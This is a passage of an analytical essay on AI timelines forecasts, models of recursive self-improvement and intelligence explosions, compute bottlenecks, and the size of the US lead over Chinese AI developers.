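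Different definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to build as what FRI's panel had in mind, yet Lifland and his colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Their early date depends on the argument's second premise, because they expect automated researchers, once developed, to build such AI soon afterwards. AI Impacts' researchers also gave an earlier date than FRI's panel for a milestone that is, if anything, more demanding.

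The conditions attached to a forecast also matter. FRI's panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive before 2100. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If governments or companies did slow it substantially because they took the forecast seriously, 2027 could pass without the milestone even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

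### METR's time horizons

Much of the case for early dates rests on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of other kinds.

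In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, which begins with GPT-2, and at 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months. Suppose that models can now do a week's work and must be able to do a year's before they can replace a company's engineers. Going from one week to 50 requires about 5.6 doublings, which would take three years at 196 days each and less than two years at four months each.

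Nobody knows whether a one-year time horizon is the right requirement for an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought one would need from three years to one, at an 80 percent success rate, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from his forecast. The change and estimates of a faster trend helped move his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers.

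The tests also became too easy. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results depended increasingly on choices in the analysis as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling and would delay a forecast by only about six weeks, but METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the best models well.

METR addressed this in November with a new set of tasks, some of which it estimates would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says, citing the news site The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand,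 but it suggests that the trend continued beyond the range of the old tests.

Other measures also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026. With scores that high, the test has little room left to measure improvement in later models.

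### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates sharply in November. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put a 50 percent chance on AI surpassing the best human researchers before 2029. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

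Their group got different dates from different methods. Extrapolating the recent rise in models' research ability gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 after they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

That last figure deserves the least trust. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied at less than 4 percent. The group couldn't establish why the model had been wrong, and published quickly with a warning that the new work might contain errors. A miss that large is a reason both to change the date and to be less sure of the model's next forecast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so few outsiders can check the estimate.

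Some people who take the risk seriously disagree with the new date. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The magazine also notes that this community is small. Its members read the same METR report and talk to one another, so several of them changing their forecasts at once is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

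### The case for later dates

Companies' records suggest that AI is much less reliable at real work than METR's chart implies. Naam calculates from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's older tests would give a figure 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

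There are ordinary reasons for a gap. METR's older tasks had answers that a computer could check, while real assignments are often vague. METR also timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might do the same job up to ten times faster. By itself, the gap would only push the forecast back. If horizons inside the companies also double every four months, they will make up a 33-fold difference in about 20 months, moving a forecast of late 2027 to mid-2029.

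Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. At 80 percent success, he says, OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the delay could be many years. But four or five months is a short record, and progress looks faster at lower success rates. According to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long.

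Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can catch a failure. An agent that succeeds a third of the time is useful if a program can test its answer and let it try again, but much less useful if its mistakes look like finished work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that apparently complete assignments can need substantial human correction.

Judgment is a related weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.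 Still, METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for later dates in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that AI could transform society but argue that it will take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products that work, and then people and institutions have to change how they operate. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. In fields where mistakes can kill people, regulators and users will go slowly for good reasons.

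The economic record so far partly supports them. Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and he sees no large effects yet on GDP or employment. That share is low, but most forecasters had expected only 4 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis counts against the argument's first premise, because transformative AI means AI that has changed the economy and society. It counts less against the AI Futures Project's milestones, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Superhuman AI researchers could therefore exist in 2028 even if the economy takes until the 2050s to change.

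### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2024, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher. He added up the growth in compute, the improvements in algorithms and the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and estimated that they would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. With a year left, agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour research tasks, which puts them well short of what he described, but his date no longer looks extreme.

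Assessments of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, differ widely. In August 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure Todd cites. At that rate, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. In November, they judged AI's contribution to AI research to be five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue has also exceeded the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam finds that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. The scenario may have been roughly right about research and revenue but badly wrong about how reliable AI would be in everyday use.

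Most people who made numerical forecasts over the last 18 months expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it too, but by less. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof.

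Todd's list includes many benchmarks and revenue figures, which have moved fastest. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or jobs by now were right. Others expected advances too soon. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and company leaders have been somewhat too optimistic in recent years. Todd says that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Hassabis has nevertheless kept moving his date closer. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had cut that to two or three years. He still lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, and admits that he uses urgent language partly to get governments' attention.

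### The date and what follows it

Even a reliable forecast of when transformative AI will arrive would not show that a short lead is decisive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of compute for experiments, for example, could limit that acceleration.

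If progress becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. The argument about short leads depends more on how much progress speeds up than on whether automation arrives in 2027 or 2032.

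## Whether AI that builds better AI would widen a lead

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI finds better algorithms that produce better AI, would widen a lead only if it made progress speed up. Several economists and philosophers have recently tried to work out when this loop would keep accelerating by itself. Their estimates put it close to the threshold for doing so, and nobody knows whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration.

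### How the loop works

Suppose a company's AI agent finds a way to train a model of the same quality with half the compute. The company can use the saved compute to train a better model. If the agent instead finds a way to run models with half the compute, the company can run twice as many agents. Either way, the company has more research labor to look for the next improvement.

Software matters most here because a company can use an improved model immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this automated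 workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

AI that builds better AI wouldn't necessarily cause explosive progress. Engineers have long used better chips to design better chips, and the chip industry hasn't left every other industry far behind. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work. In AI, they have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether research labor grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

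### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this contest into a formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half the compute to train a model of given capability. Let C be the capability of the company's AI, and let Ȧ be the amount by which A improves each month. They describe the links between these with elasticities. The elasticity ε(Ȧ,C), for example, is the percentage by which monthly improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. With human staff and compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

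ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is their effect through better AI. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises later monthly gains by 0.4 percent directly and by another 0.7 percent through better AI. The total is 1.1, so monthly gains grow proportionally faster than efficiency, and the growth rate rises. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero unless the company adds people or chips.

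To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

They estimated the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They estimated the capability gained from algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They found almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, which is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, but the other two imply that it must be at least 0.15, or about 15 percent per point.

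Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback loop of AI building better AI isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

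An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If AI had given no help over the first seven points and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the return over those nine would be right at the threshold. A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress substantially. At 9 percent a point, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength needed to reach the threshold, so each improvement leads to another 0.6 times its size, and the whole series adds up to about 2.5 times the original improvement. As long as staff and chips kept growing, progress could therefore settle at roughly 2.5 times the pace they would produce alone, without an explosion.

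Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in many such models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

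In his model both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people hold up the whole project. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gets little more done on any of them. The condition is that two returns must both exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

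capability return = rate at which the human-only share of work shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and a capability return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). For the capability return, he uses METR's time horizons and estimates that AI can take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before with each doubling of the horizon. This assumes that task length is a good measure of difficulty, which it may not be for work that depends on judgment.

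When he varied his assumptions over their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. More usefully, he found that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

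Other estimates are more favorable to an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. They calculate that if the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a return of 0.9 would mean a slowdown, and the difference between 0.9 and 1.2 is well within the measurement error.

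Even a real acceleration might cover only work that a computer can check. If AI speeds up only one part of the process, the other parts soon limit the whole. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can get only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that "growth spurts" are likely, and that AI may improve quickly in software and mathematics but slowly in messier fields. A developer could then have an enormous lead in optimizing code but a modest one in most of what a government wants AI to do.

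### How long each round takes

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many of these models share:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is the capability of the AI, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. A grows exponentially if r is 1, slower than exponentially if r is less than 1, and becomes infinite on a finite date if r is more than 1. With r = 2 and k = 1, for example, A = 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is the date on which A becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite. The equation could still describe growth well for a while before some limit takes over.

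He objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real loop goes in rounds. A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then. It can still grow far faster than exponentially. If each round adds A² to capability A, for example, capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806.

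For that to happen, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined a similar case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord thinks it is much more likely that rounds have a minimum length. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

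Ord finds it especially plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds, then settle into a new, faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens at capability levels that nobody has reached. This is a problem for any government that hopes to wait for clear evidence.

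Even without an explosion, self-improvement may be neither safe nor slow, since research could still become ten times as fast. Ord himself expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

### Whether compute stops the loop

AI systems that do AI research would also need chips for their experiments. If a company suddenly had a million of these systems, most might be left waiting for chips. Whether this would happen depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for instance by picking only the most promising ones to run.

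*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. In the other, researchers have to run experiments at close to the scale of the latest frontier models, and those experiments need more and more compute. Labor and compute then become strong complements, and adding labor alone achieves very little. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

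OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. Experiments are therefore important, but they may not have to be large. Researchers already predict the performance of big models from much smaller ones, and AI might help them do it better, though an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one.

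There is also some evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale. If so, better algorithms may help little without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T now stands for training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

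Companies could help settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra compute and comparing the results. More cheaply, they could ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

If compute turns out to be the limit, a lead in chips will matter more than a lead in months. The company or country with more chips will pull ahead even if it starts slightly behind, and automating research will do little to change the order. This would weaken the argument about short leads but strengthen the argument for controlling chips. Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't account for this possibility, because his model leaves out compute for experiments and training. Adding those limits could only make an explosion less likely.

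### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop would go very far. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume sustained growth of a kind rare in the history of technology. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and physical limits will eventually end it. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in what computers can do, as in chess. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

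The recent models already account for ideas getting harder to find, and an explosion is still possible in them. The point about linear improvement is less certain, because it depends on the scale used. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, so it is unclear which description is right.

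Thorstad has a stronger case when asking for evidence that growth would continue through many doublings. Each of the estimates above comes from a few years of data, and Tadepalli assumes that the same relationships will hold at every level of capability. But Thorstad is disputing the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The argument about short leads could hold with much less growth, if a few doublings came before the rival had time to respond.

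### What each growth pattern does to a six-month lead

Ord's equations and those of Cunningham and colleagues describe the growth of one developer's AI. The figures below illustrate what the equations imply for a race between two hypothetical developers who follow exactly the same path six months apart and don't affect each other. The figures are not a forecast.

| Growth of capability | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
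|---|---|
| One unit a month, starting from zero | 1.33 when the leader is at month 24; 1.11 at month 60 |
| Doubling every four months | 2.8 throughout |
| Doubling every month | 64 throughout |
| 1/(T − t) | 1.25 when the leader is 24 months from T; 2 at six months; 7 at one month |
| Leveling off at a shared ceiling | Returns to 1 when both reach it |

Suppose the follower stays six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.5 doublings ahead, which makes it 2¹·⁵, or about 2.8, times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, which makes it 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. In both cases the ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does, and it rises only if growth speeds up.

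If self-improvement shortens the doubling time from four months to one, and the leader gets there six months before the follower, the ratio between them climbs from 2.8 to 64 over those six months. It stays at 64 once the follower also starts doubling every month. In Ord's sequence, growth finally levels off, and the follower catches up completely six months after the leader reaches the limit.

Growth of the form 1/(T − t) differs because it keeps speeding up. When the leader is s months from T, the follower is s + 6 months from it, and the ratio between them is (s + 6)/s. Two years before T, the leader is only 25% better, and a government might reasonably conclude that the race is close. Almost all of the widening happens in the last few months, when a limit on generation time or compute is also most likely to make the formula fail.

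What "64 times as capable" would mean in practice is also unclear. If it refers to algorithmic efficiency, figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that each doubling is worth roughly 4.5 points on Epoch's index. A ratio of 2.8 would then be nearly 7 points, and a ratio of 64 would be 27. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. A 27-point lead would be hard to miss, though the follower would still have a very useful system.

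Other scales can exaggerate the gap. Ord notes that a measure like METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task. A rival model that failed one such task in a hundred would then be infinitely far behind on that measure, though almost as capable in practice.

### If the follower learns from the leader

In reality, the two developers do affect each other, because the follower can copy the leader. Let G be the gap between them in doublings, e the number of extra doublings the leader gains each month through its own work, and c the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Then

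change in G per month = e − c × G

The gap stops changing when e = c × G, so it settles at e/c even if the leader is always faster at research. For example, if the leader gains an extra 0.3 doublings a month and the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settles at three doublings, which makes the leader eight times as capable. If the follower closes three tenths of the gap each month, it settles at one doubling, which makes the leader twice as capable.

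The argument about short leads requires the stronger assumption that being ahead speeds up the leader's research further. Suppose each doubling of the gap gives the leader another 0.05 doublings a month. If the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap now settles at six doublings, or 64-fold. If each doubling gave the leader 0.1 or more, the gap would never settle. Whether it settles therefore depends on whether being ahead adds to the lead faster than the follower can reduce it by copying. The usual claims that a self-improving leader must pull away omit this comparison.

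### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research, nearly all of them self-reported. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. To calculate this share, staff divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company used its own models in the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it classified a particular task.

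The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is striking, but it implies a smaller rise in speed. If AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and the staff did the rest as before, they would finish in 74 percent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The speed-up could be higher because AI also helps with the remaining work. It could be lower if AI's share was mostly routine or if the staff spent much of the saved time checking AI's work.

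Other figures have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Its researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. These tests measure the missing skill, judgment, more directly, though choosing between next steps is easier than setting the direction of a project.

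OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* to have built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI also says that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't use its chips this way unless it expected a benefit, but the share probably started very low. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 model still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

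The most relevant evidence concerns whether AI itself is improving faster. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's and METR's findings may be compatible, since a recent rise might not yet count as sustained and METR's range extends well below a doubling.

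The slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's real time horizon is hard to reconcile with an explosion already under way and fits better with a moderate speed-up in the parts of research that AI does well.

A speed-up of 1.7 would make a six-month lead worth about ten months of progress at the old pace. That advantage is far from decisive, and it exists only if the rival doesn't have the same help. Google's leaders say their company does. According to *2027*, a post on a personal newsletter, co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models. If all the leading companies are accelerating together, none of them is pulling away from the others as a result.

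### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers also disagree about the loop of AI building better AI, and their views partly depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

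Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to rapid progress prove wrong. They have also seen internal systems that academics haven't. But people who believe in an explosion are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too. One told the interviewers that colleagues might think someone who raised the subject was a crackpot. The sample can't show which group is right. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate most of the company figures from 2026.

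The interviewees' reasons are more informative than the numbers. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected good ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which even experts with decades of experience do poorly. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, but only two people clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

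Six people worried that whoever automated research first would concentrate power, and one feared that the winner would control AI development permanently. This would be more likely if the leader kept its best models to itself. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep them private and only a fifth expected public release. A company that sells access to its best research model helps its competitors and uses up chips it could have used for its own research.

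Others thought that companies would have to release their models anyway to earn revenue and keep investors happy. Three doubted that secrecy would preserve an advantage for long, partly because rivals often discover the same things independently.

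## How large AI leads are and how rivals catch up

By most recent measurements, China's best AI models perform about as well as American ones did four to seven months earlier. The United States also has more compute, probably five to 16 times as much. The two leads needn't grow or shrink together. Several Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth as much compute as the biggest American companies. A third way to measure a lead is by how much better the leader's best model is on a given day, which can give a different impression.

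### Months behind on the same tests

Researchers calculate a lag in months by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American model released in January, China is five months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated the lag for each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, using its index of many benchmarks. American companies had the best model throughout. China was seven months behind on average, with a low of four months and a high of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. 80,000 Hours gives a more recent figure of about six and a half months, across dozens of tests.

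Nearly all of China's leading models have open weights, while the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. The drop from seven months to four is poor evidence that China is catching up, since the two studies used different rules. Epoch had earlier estimated that open models were three months behind, so by that comparison the gap had grown slightly.

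The lag also varies between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

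That narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen, and AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match them. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and found it far behind the leading American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

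### What the lag leaves out

These calculations include only models that outsiders have been able to test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company offered it to selected partners. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to China's lag behind that model. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so nobody knows how large the overall correction should be.

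The measured size of a lead also depends on the choice of tests, because companies train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private tests. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for its Kimi K3 model, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But on FrontierMath, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which is weighted 58 percent toward agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch's broader index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

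This kind of lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower can take much longer to reach the leader's current level. Extending recent trends, scaling01 estimates that China will match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its April release, roughly twice the lag measured the usual way, though the forecast has a wide margin of error.

The difference would matter in a takeoff. Suppose two developers each gain 16 points a year on Epoch's index, and the leader is eight points, or six months, ahead. The leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't. Six months later the leader is 16 points ahead, and the follower would need a year at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. But the usual calculation still gives a lag of six months, because the follower has just reached the level at which the leader began to speed up. A government that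 watched only this figure could miss the first six months of an intelligence explosion.

### The gap on a given day

Some comparisons make the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny. In April 2026, *Fortune* reported that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Rogelberg, 2026). The index put the American lead at 2.7 percent, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

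Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the difference in points between two models is meaningful but the percentage difference isn't. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage, but the ratings measure which answers people like. Two models can answer everyday questions equally well even if only one of them can do a day's research unsupervised.

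Epoch found an average gap of eight points between the best closed and open models in early 2026, about as much as OpenAI's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as in the rough conversion used earlier, eight points would be equivalent to getting 3.4 times as much out of the same chips. An advantage of this size would be useful to a company or an army, but it is far smaller than the 64-fold gap that a very fast takeoff might produce.

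### How much compute each side has

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's compute advantage over China at about nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one. The AI Futures Project gives China 15 percent of the world's AI compute and other countries besides the United States 10 percent, which implies that the United States has 75 percent, or five times China's share.

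Rented chips could account for most of the difference. Chinese companies rent American chips in data centers abroad, and analysts can count these toward the country that owns them or the country that uses them. If the ratio is 16 to one when all of them count as American, moving just 4 percent of the two countries' combined compute to China's side makes it nine to one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a rough attempt to find upper and lower bounds, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. The world total is about 20 million, so even the lowest estimate is more than 3 percent of all AI compute.

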